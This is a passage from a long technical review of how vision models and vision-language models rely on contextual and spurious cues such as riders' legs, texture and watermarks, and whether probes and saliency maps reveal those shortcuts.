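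The grids are the clearest evidence for a pure context effect, because no model could have memorised them. The background result is harder to interpret. A follow-up experiment on animals removed the background by cropping each picture to the lower half, which shows the legs. This also removed the head and most of the body, which identify the animal and trigger the expectation. The share of usual answers fell by about 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21. Roughly half of the answers that changed therefore became some other wrong number, so the models were evidently bad at counting as well as biased.

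Newer models have improved unevenly. Vo and colleagues measured 30.7% for GPT-5. *BaseRSI* (2026), a paper on a method for improving vision-language models, reports results for two of the altered animals. In 21 runs, recent closed models counted two legs on a three-legged bird every time. For a five-legged wolf, GPT-6.1 Terra answered five in all three of its runs, and the other models answered four in all 18 of theirs. Two pictures are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that the problem persisted in late 2026.

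### Information that may not reach the answer

When a model misses an absent handlebar, its internal numbers may not encode the absence, or they may encode it and the model may answer "visible" anyway. Luo and colleagues investigated this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to see whether two kinds of picture can be told apart from them. They couldn't inspect these numbers in the nine models from the main test, which they had queried through an online service, so they ran a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on their own computers. With reasoning, it detected only 29.4% of the missing parts.

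The probe distinguished edited photographs from originals with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer through the last. The model's own answers, given without reasoning, had an AUC of 0.82. This suggests that the model encodes the difference between edited and original photographs but does not fully use it when answering.

Luo and colleagues warn that the probe may be detecting traces of the editing rather than the missing part. The AI editor redrew the pictures it altered, and most edited copies differed from their originals in resolution. The probe already reached 0.87 at the first layer, which is early for a model to represent the absence of a handlebar. A probe limited to a region far from the missing part also did as well as one that used the part's former location (0.734 and 0.727).

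The researchers also changed the model's internal numbers by adding the average difference between their values for edited photographs and for originals. The model then detected 65.2% of the missing parts in a held-out set, up from 27.9%, but it also wrongly reported 21.8% of present parts as not visible, up from 2.8%. Its average accuracy over the two kinds of photograph rose from 62.6% to 71.7%. This is consistent with the model having information it had not been using, but a model that only became more likely to answer "not visible" might improve similarly.

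Vo and colleagues found a similar gap in LLaVA-OneVision, another small model. A probe on the part of the model that processes images distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95.3% of the time, while the full model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The same objection probably applies, since the five-legged animals had been through an extra round of image generation. A test with plain rectangles avoids it because there was no editing to detect. The probe distinguished four rectangles from five with 99.4% accuracy, while the full model managed 65.5%. So this model loses information between processing the image and answering, even when nothing about the objects suggests there should be four.

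### Context and expectation in broader tests

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) tests context cues using real photographs that still contain the object. Its 2,400 multiple-choice questions cover nine types of misleading cue, including backgrounds, accompanying objects and unusual sizes. In one example, a person holds a boot over a sink near a bottle of mouthwash. A model asked to identify the item being held upright chose "a container for liquids".

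The models are now out of date. The best of them, GPT-4V, averaged 80.9%, with 85.3% on accompanying objects, 83.6% on backgrounds and 67.6% on relative size. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 58.1%. The benchmark has no versions of the photographs without the cue, so we can't tell how many of the errors the cue caused, or whether accompanying objects mislead models less than size does. GPT-4V also wrote the questions, which may have helped its score.

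*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much expectation matters in general for current models. The benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, 58% of them with pictures. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and when a model had to answer all four correctly on four tries each, the same five models succeeded on an average of 85.8% of the groups.

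An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. The model had answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked a changed detail in only 8%. Expectation therefore seems to cause a small share of errors on simple questions in general, though it can be the main cause when a picture contradicts what the model expects. These shares are approximate, and the researchers had picked questions that earlier models got wrong.

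Four models were scored on both this test and MissingBench-Verified, and they ranked differently on the two. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.1% of the easy questions correctly on a single try and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 87.1%, but Gemini detected 70.1% of the missing parts and GPT-6.1 Sol only 46.9%. The settings may have differed, since Kelly and colleagues ran the models at high reasoning effort. Still, a difference that large suggests that a good score on simple visual questions poorly predicts whether a model will detect that a bicycle has no handlebar.

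## Experiments with artificial cues: shape, texture and ease of learning

A classifier can treat a cyclist's bent legs as the shape of a bicycle frame only if it uses outlines. Ordinary photographs are a poor test of whether it does, because an object's outline, surface and colour nearly always indicate the same label. Researchers have therefore made artificial images in which these cues indicate different labels or one of them is missing.

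### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks), made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which alters a picture until its fine patterns match those of a second picture, while keeping the layout roughly the same. One image shows a cat with the wrinkled skin of an elephant. A viewer's answer, "cat" or "elephant", shows whether they relied on shape or texture.

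The researchers made 1,280 of them from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, one of which was "bicycle". They showed each image briefly to people, who then picked a category, and gave the same images to four networks trained on ImageNet. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all now old, had lower scores: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

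This preference for texture is not built into convolutional networks. Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

For man-made objects, texture is hard to separate from shape. The bottle texture, for example, was a photograph of many bottles side by side. A similar bicycle texture would contain many small wheels and frames, and a network that gave the texture answer might be responding to their shapes.

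The score also has weaknesses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, although the first recognises almost nothing. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. Across a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, on average 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture when any ImageNet label was allowed, corresponding to a shape bias of 16%. When only the preselected labels counted, the figures for the same networks and the same images were 20% and 30%, corresponding to a shape bias of 40%.

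Kim and colleagues also asked people to identify the two cues separately. People's answers agreed at 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the gap between people and networks may therefore be due to textures that people could not make out.

### Silhouettes and scrambled parts

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, removed texture by testing VGG-19 on black silhouettes of 20 animals and 20 man-made objects. The correct label was among the network's five highest-scoring ones for 13 of the man-made objects and 7 of the animals. On a separate set of 40 line drawings, which people recognised easily, it succeeded on only 2. A tandem bicycle was not one of the two, but the network gave "tandem" a probability well above chance. Baker and colleagues suggest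 that the even curve of the wheels may explain this.

They then took six silhouettes that the network had recognised, including a camel and a violin, and rearranged the parts. This destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the short stretches of edge. The network still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six. People named 23% of the scrambled silhouettes after seeing them for one second, and 37% with unlimited time. When the original silhouettes were given sawtooth edges, people could still recognise them but the network could not.

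Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks use local pieces of contour and have no access to an object's overall shape. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong for an experiment with six objects, especially since the network gave the correct label, on average, more than twice as high a probability when the parts were in the right places than when they were not.

Some of VGG-19's errors suggest how a network could mistake a leg for part of a bicycle. When shown a bear whose outline had been simplified to mostly straight lines, it gave answers such as "warplane" and "stretcher", which have similar straight edges but a different overall shape. A network that works this way could treat the two straight edges of a shin as a frame tube without detecting anything like a whole frame.

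### Classifying from small patches

BagNet is a network that cannot use overall shape at all. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it by changing a ResNet-50 so that it examines small square patches separately. Each patch gets a score for every label, and the score of the photograph is the average over its N patches:

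score for "bicycle" = (1/N) Σ (score of each patch for "bicycle")

The positions of the patches make no difference. As Brendel and Bethge put it, a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on their repainted version of it. The table shows how often the correct label was among a network's top five predictions when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

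| Network | Patch size in pixels | ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole picture | 92.9% | 79.0% |

Small patches are therefore enough to classify most ImageNet images, so a network trained on ImageNet can do well without learning much about how the parts of an object fit together. Small patches are much less useful once the textures are removed.

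BagNet's strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, was often fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. In this real case, a body part overlapping the object counted as evidence for it, and the network needed only a small patch to use it. In the earlier example of a bicycle 196 pixels long, a patch 33 pixels wide covers about 30 cm of the scene, which is enough for a shoe on a pedal or a bent knee but not for a whole leg.

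BagNet shows that a network can classify photographs from local patterns alone, but not whether ordinary networks do so. VGG-16 comes close. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept their local patterns, its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures very hard to recognise. They also covered patches of a photograph one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the effects of covering each patch separately add up to the effect of covering them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks, which do more to combine evidence from distant parts of the picture.

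### Removing one cue at a time

A network can favour texture when the cues disagree and still need shape to recognise ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore dispute Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion. They object that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the picture. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

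In their own experiment, they weakened one kind of information at a time instead of making cues conflict. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and they removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

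| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained with captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

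Shuffling 36 pieces was by far the most damaging change. Burgert and colleagues interpret this shuffling as removing local shape, such as the form of a single part, and conclude that these networks rely mainly on it.

The size of the pieces explains much of the apparent conflict between this and the BagNet result. A classifier that works from small patches ought to tolerate shuffling, but only if the patches stay whole. A photograph 224 pixels wide, cut into a 6 by 6 grid, gives pieces about 37 pixels wide. Only about 2% of 33 by 33 pixel patches fit inside one piece, compared with about 44% for a 3 by 3 grid. The large drop is therefore what one would expect from a network that uses patterns about 30 pixels wide, whether those patterns are called local shape or texture.

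Another difficulty is that the changes may differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that even these percentages are not comparable. For instance, moving a picture five pixels to one side sharply lowers the shape measures, although the object is just as recognisable.

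Jiang and colleagues instead measure how much harder each change makes it to tell the categories apart. They describe every picture by a fixed set of features that does not come from the networks under test, and compute a ratio J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. They blurred pictures to suppress texture and smoothly warped them to suppress shape, then compared the two at equal damage. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping, which again suggests that texture is the more important cue.

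This does not settle the matter either, because blurring also weakens thin shapes. At one of the blur strengths Jiang and colleagues used, a spoke one pixel wide would keep only about 20% of its contrast at the centre, a frame tube four pixels wide about 70%, and a shin 12 pixels wide nearly all of it. Blurring a photograph of a cyclist would therefore remove more of the bicycle's shape than of the rider's. They also replaced shuffling with warping, which keeps neighbouring parts together, so this change may explain some of the reversal.

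The studies disagree more about what to call the cues and how to rank them than about how the networks behave. All of them are compatible with the idea that older convolutional networks depend heavily on patterns a few dozen pixels wide, which include both surface texture and short pieces of contour. There is much less evidence that those networks use an object's whole outline.

### Where newer models stand

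Newer networks are closer to people on most of these tests. CLIP kept almost the same share of its accuracy as people did under every change that Burgert and colleagues made. The transformers that Jiang and colleagues tested generally held up better than the convolutional networks under blurring and warping. Modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy that a ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffle, although some of that gain may come from training on pictures with pieces cut out or mixed, which resemble shuffled ones.

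Kim and colleagues built a cleaner set of test images, with shape cues from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and texture cues from ten others, such as strawberries. They scored each cue by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the network's full list, so a correct label in second place scores 0.5. A standard ResNet-50 had almost no preference for either cue, whereas versions of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels, clearly favoured shape. Each category supplies only one type of cue, so the balance depends on which categories the researchers chose. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones were more sensitive to both cues.

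*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) cites findings that vision-language models are more shape-biased than the image-processing networks inside them, and that the wording of the prompt can shift this bias. It also cites evidence that these models largely miss abstract shapes formed by the arrangement of things in a scene. Preferring shape to texture is evidently different from being able to perceive a whole configuration. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested that ability in 86 networks, using images that contain the same parts in different arrangements. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor shape bias fully explained how well a network did.

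### Two hypotheses about the legs

If a classifier uses a rider's legs to recognise a bicycle, it could do so in at least two ways. It could respond to a local pattern, such as bare skin beside a sock, a shoe on a pedal or the edge of a pair of cycling shorts. Or it could respond to the legs' outline, using the angles between thigh, shin and foot as it uses the angles of a bicycle frame. Only in the second case would the legs be a pseudo-shape cue in the full sense.

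An experiment could distinguish between the two hypotheses by changing only the legs in the photograph. The design below is a proposal, and its results are predictions.

| Change to the legs | "Bicycle" score if they act as a local pattern | "Bicycle" score if they act as an outline |
|---|---|---|
| Fill them with flat grey, keeping the outline | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Cut them into small patches and shuffle these within the leg area | Stays about the same | Falls |
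| Straighten them, with the same clothes and shoes | Stays about the same | Falls |

A bent knee doesn't fit neatly into either column, because it is part of an outline but small enough to fit in a 33-pixel patch. Shuffling image patches of two sizes would help show whether the classifier relies on it. Large patches can keep the knee intact while separating it from the hip and foot, whereas small patches would break up the knee as well. If the score held up with large patches but fell with small ones, the bend of the knee would be the likely cue.

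Each of these edits can also lower the score for reasons unrelated to legs. Grey legs look odd, shuffling creates false edges, and straightening the legs uncovers parts of the frame and hides others. The tester could make the same edits to the rider's arms to see how much of the drop in score comes from the editing itself. The tester could also study posture without editing, by photographing the same person in the same clothes on a plain stool, first with the legs bent as if pedalling and then with the legs stretched out. Neither picture contains a bicycle, so a higher "bicycle" score for the first would be good evidence that posture is a cue, although the difference could still come from the knee alone.

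Older convolutional networks probably rely more on the local pattern or the bent knee than on the outline of the legs, since they still classify scrambled objects well. The outline is a more plausible cue for CLIP and other recent models, but nobody seems to have tested this on legs.

### Why training settles on the easier cue

Training can lead a classifier to favour a rider's legs even though the wheels and frame are more reliable evidence of a bicycle. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this with two properties of a cue: predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the picture. A cue that covers many pixels or varies strongly is more available than one that is small, faint or hidden in a complicated pattern.

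A small invented example shows how availability can outweigh predictivity. Half of the training photographs show bicycles. The classifier has two signals, and its score is

score = a × (legs signal) + b × (wheels signal)

where a positive score means "bicycle". The wheels signal is +1 for every bicycle and −1 for everything else, so it is right 100% of the time. The legs signal is three times as strong, at +3 when riding legs are visible and −3 when they are not, but it matches the label in only 90% of the photographs of each kind. Both weights, a and b, start at zero. Training then lowers the average logistic loss, a standard loss for two-way choices, with a step size of 1.

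| Steps | Weight on legs (a) | Weight on wheels (b) | Score, ridden bicycle | Score, parked bicycle | Training photographs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 4.10 | −3.10 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.71 | −0.75 | 90% |
| 9 | 0.49 | 1.44 | 2.90 | −0.03 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.53 | 2.96 | 0.10 | 100% |

For the first nine steps, the classifier follows the legs whenever the two signals disagree, and it gets every parked bicycle wrong. At the tenth step, it starts to follow the perfect cue instead. If both signals had a strength of 1, the classifier would get parked bicycles right from the first step, so the delay is entirely due to the difference in strength. A developer who stopped training before the tenth step would be left with the legs rule. A strong enough penalty on large weights would have the same result, because it keeps the weights close to their initial proportions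 of 2.4 to 1.

This classifier is linear and eventually corrects itself. Hermann and colleagues studied when networks do not. They generated artificial data with two cues, a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut cue that was usually less reliable but up to 64 times as strong. The best possible classifier also makes some use of the weaker evidence, so they subtracted that amount:

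shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on the shortcut

Reliance here means how much more closely a network's answers follow the shortcut cue than the core cue. When the two cues were equally reliable, networks relied more on the stronger one. When the shortcut was strong enough, they relied on it even though it was less reliable than the core cue. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single hidden layer with a nonlinear step was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

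They also derived a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Under several simplifying approximations, such a network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product

availability × μ

where μ is the distance of each label's average from the midpoint between the labels, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. By this rule, the less reliable cue needs to be only about 1.24 times as available to have more influence.

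An object's size in the picture had a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it more than the best classifier would, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. On Waterbirds, networks recognised birds on misleading backgrounds more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took the colour out of the background.

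A rider's legs are probably more available than a bicycle frame by this standard, since a shin is about three times as wide as a tube. Bicycle wheels are large, but they consist mostly of thin spokes with the street showing through. Nobody has measured the availability of legs or bicycle parts, so this comparison only suggests that legs could be an easy cue.

### Reliable cues early in training

The order of training may also matter. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) overlaid the photographs in CIFAR-10 with faint textures, one for each of the ten labels. They varied how often the texture matched the object, which they call the precision of the cue, and then tested networks on pictures where the texture never matched the object.

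In one experiment, researchers trained two kinds of convolutional network from scratch. In the first stage the precision varied, and in the second the texture always matched the object. The table shows how often the networks named the object and how often they named the texture in pictures where the two conflicted.

| Early precision | Object, after the first stage | Texture, after the first stage | Object, after one pass of the second stage | Texture, after one pass of the second stage |
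|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

At 75% precision, the networks mostly followed the texture, even though it was wrong in a quarter of the training pictures and the object was never wrong. This resembles the first nine steps of the legs example and has the same limitation, because the networks had not learned much about the objects. For them, a texture that was right three times in four was the better guide. Even with an uninformative texture they named only 30.5% of the objects, while the fully trained ResNet-18 in Carter and colleagues' study got 95.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right.

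Park and colleagues also tested pretrained networks, keeping their internal features fixed and training only a simple classifier on top. These were much better at still recognising the object. As precision rose from 10% to 75%, the share of conflicting pictures in which they named the object fell from 56.9% to 44.9%, and at 100% precision it dropped to 11.4%. Over the same range, accuracy on pictures where the texture fitted as it had in training rose from 57.9% to 100%, so a developer using only that ordinary test would have chosen the classifier that depended most on the texture.

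Degrading the training pictures while leaving the texture perfectly reliable did not reduce the reliance on texture, and these classifiers named the object in only 5.6% of conflicting pictures. Making the texture unreliable did reduce it, but the second stage of the first experiment shows how quickly that benefit can disappear. Similarly, a network that first learned from plenty of parked bicycles could still come to depend on riders if developers later trained it on photographs from cycle races.

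## Whether saliency maps reveal a shortcut that is known to be there

Nobody knows exactly which cues an ordinary classifier has learned, so there is usually nothing to check its saliency map against. Researchers therefore plant a cue of their own, as Park and colleagues did with their textures. Researchers add something like a watermark to the training photographs for one label, then test whether the trained network relies on it by adding it to other pictures and seeing if the answers change. If the network relies on the cue, a good saliency map should be bright where the cue appears.

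The saliency map should also be darker over the cue for a network that ignores it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rider's legs are bright on the maps of 90% of networks that rely on them and 80% of networks that don't. If half of all networks rely on legs, seeing them bright on a map raises the probability that a given network relies on them from 50% to only 53%. The most useful studies therefore compare both kinds of network on the same pictures.

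### Maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether maps depend at all on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of an Inception network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, block by block from output to input. At each stage they made new maps of the same photograph. A map that stays the same cannot depend on the weights they replaced.

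Input-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps looked the same even when all the weights were random. It works like the input gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU unit during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM, which gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation, also failed.

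Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the picture fades in from black and multiplies the total by the pixel values, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still recognisable on the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone who looks only at the brightness of each region would miss that change.

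In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, although the network trained on shuffled labels had learned nothing general about digits.

One reason is that multiplying by the pixel values lets the picture itself show through. Another is that convolution tends to pick out edges. Take a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is

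∂S / ∂x = Σₖ aₖwₖ

where k runs over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel, wₖ is the filter weight that falls on it, and aₖ is 1 if the unit there is active and 0 if not. In a patch of clear sky the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and the gradient changes with it. Even a random filter therefore produces something like a line drawing. In a photograph of a cyclist, such a drawing would include the shins as well as the frame.

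Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the pictures. Most ImageNet photographs have one object in the middle, and a random network may respond to it because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld joined small photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of labels. In their examples, the trained network's guided backpropagation map was bright only on the espresso, while a random network's map covered both pictures. They conclude that failing the test is a poor reason to reject the method, and that passing it may mean little.

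Their examples do show that guided backpropagation can depend on training. But a typical photograph of a cyclist also has one subject in the middle. If the photograph's map looks the same for a trained network and a random one, it can't show what the trained network learned about legs.

### Three kinds of explanation

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) went further in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting cues in images. They used hand X-rays, from which a network estimates the patient's stage of growth, knee X-rays, and photographs of different dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a slight background blur, and it always appeared with one label.

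To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to pictures that lacked it and that the network had not given the cue's label. The spurious score was the share of these pictures that the network then switched to that label. They counted networks scoring above 0.85 as relying on the cue, and networks scoring below 0.1 for every cue and label as normal.

They then tested three kinds of explanation:

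- **Saliency maps.** They used input gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture.
- **Concept scores.** A method called TCAV estimates how much a label depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as "hospital tag".
- **Training examples.** Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much each one affected the network's result on a test picture.

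They measured how closely each saliency map resembled an ideal map that marks only the cue. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 is a moderate resemblance and anything above 0.75 is a strong one. The table gives the results for pictures with the tag.

| | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Knees, network relies on tag | Knees, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
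|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, the input-gradient map resembled the tag slightly more for the normal network than for the one that relied on the tag. Guided backpropagation had failed the 2018 tests, but it separated the two kinds of network about as well as the other methods or better, which lends some support to Yona and Greenfeld. None of the four methods reliably showed that a network depended on the background blur.

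A user who doesn't suspect the tag may have only pictures without it. To simulate this, the researchers compared the two networks' maps on untagged pictures and concluded that the maps would not alert the user. Their results are less clear than that, because the maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. But any two networks trained separately will probably have somewhat different maps, and a user normally has only one network, with no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

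TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them by name, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It did not detect the blur even when the user tested for it. If the user tested only medically relevant concepts, the scores gave no sign that anything was wrong. Similarly, tagged training pictures rose in the ranking of training examples only if the user knew to start from a tagged test picture.

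The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Relies on cue, no warning | Relies on cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
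| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. SmoothGrad maps may have made people a little warier, since those who saw them rated the faulty classifier one point lower than people with no explanation did. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because people who had the warning and no explanation rated the faulty classifier one point higher than the normal one.

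Adebayo and colleagues advise using a saliency map to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, on pictures that contain the cue and for the label associated with it. The false alarms in their own experiments suggest that the user also needs a normal network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score that applies to every type of explanation and, contrary to their broader conclusion, argues that some of them may detect unknown spurious correlations.

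### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

False alarms matter less if a method finds every cue that a network relies on. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer when a trigger appears. They planted 12 by training a ResNet-50 on altered ImageNet pictures. For one trojan, they pasted a smiley emoji into one in 3,000 pictures and labelled those pictures "bullfrog". The network then answered "bullfrog" for 95.8% of new pictures with the emoji added.

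The triggers were pasted patches, style changes to the whole picture, and ordinary objects such as forks. The researchers tested the saliency methods on the patches, which had known outlines and worked at least 92% of the time. They used 16 standard methods to make maps for a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured how well each map correlated with the area covered by the patch. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

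These were favourable conditions, because every test picture contained the trigger. Someone looking for an unknown trojan might have no such pictures. The measure may be a little too strict, since a map that is bright only on the emoji's eyes would correlate weakly with the whole patch but could still alert a user. Even so, if a map does no better than an edge detector, there is little reason to think it reflects the network.

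### Learned or merely visible

A watermark study from February 2026 gives the most direct evidence on whether maps respond to what a network has learned or to what stands out in the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained convolutional networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs in three settings:

- **Confounded.** A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful cue.
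- **Balanced.** It appeared on half of each, so it was no help.
- **Absent.** No training picture had it.

They tested every network on all three kinds of picture. The table shows the AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5.

| Training setting | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
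| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks from the confounded setting did much worse when the watermark stopped being informative, which confirms that they had learned to use it. The researchers then made maps of the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using five methods. Two were versions of LRP, with the settings that had exposed the horse tag in the PASCAL photographs. For each map, they computed

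relative importance = average importance per pixel in the watermark area / average importance per pixel in the whole picture

This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was visible and about 1 when it was not, in all three settings. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced setting explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained without the watermark. An edge filter, which does not use the network at all, produced a similar pattern.

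The researchers also reversed the pixel coding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before, but with three of the methods, including integrated gradients and the basic form of LRP, the watermark now mostly lowered the importance of the area it covered. These two methods in effect multiply by the pixel value, so a pixel with the value 0 gets no importance, whatever the network does with it.

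In a second experiment, they changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. In the confounded setting, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained in this setting scored an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 when brightness was uninformative, so they relied on it heavily. Four of the five saliency methods gave brightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, gave brightness extra importance in both dark and bright pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to use it.

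So the maps responded mostly to what was visible and only slightly to what the networks had learned. Some of the importance they gave the watermark may still have been genuine. The networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark evidently affected their scores. A bright region can therefore mark something that influences a network's output, even if the network hasn't learned it as a shortcut.

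Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the importance values, as is common in published heatmaps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the signs depended on the weights more than any other part of an integrated-gradients map, so a comparison that kept them might have separated the settings better. Clark and colleagues used one type of network and did not test Grad-CAM or the plain input gradient, the two methods that clearly passed the 2018 checks.

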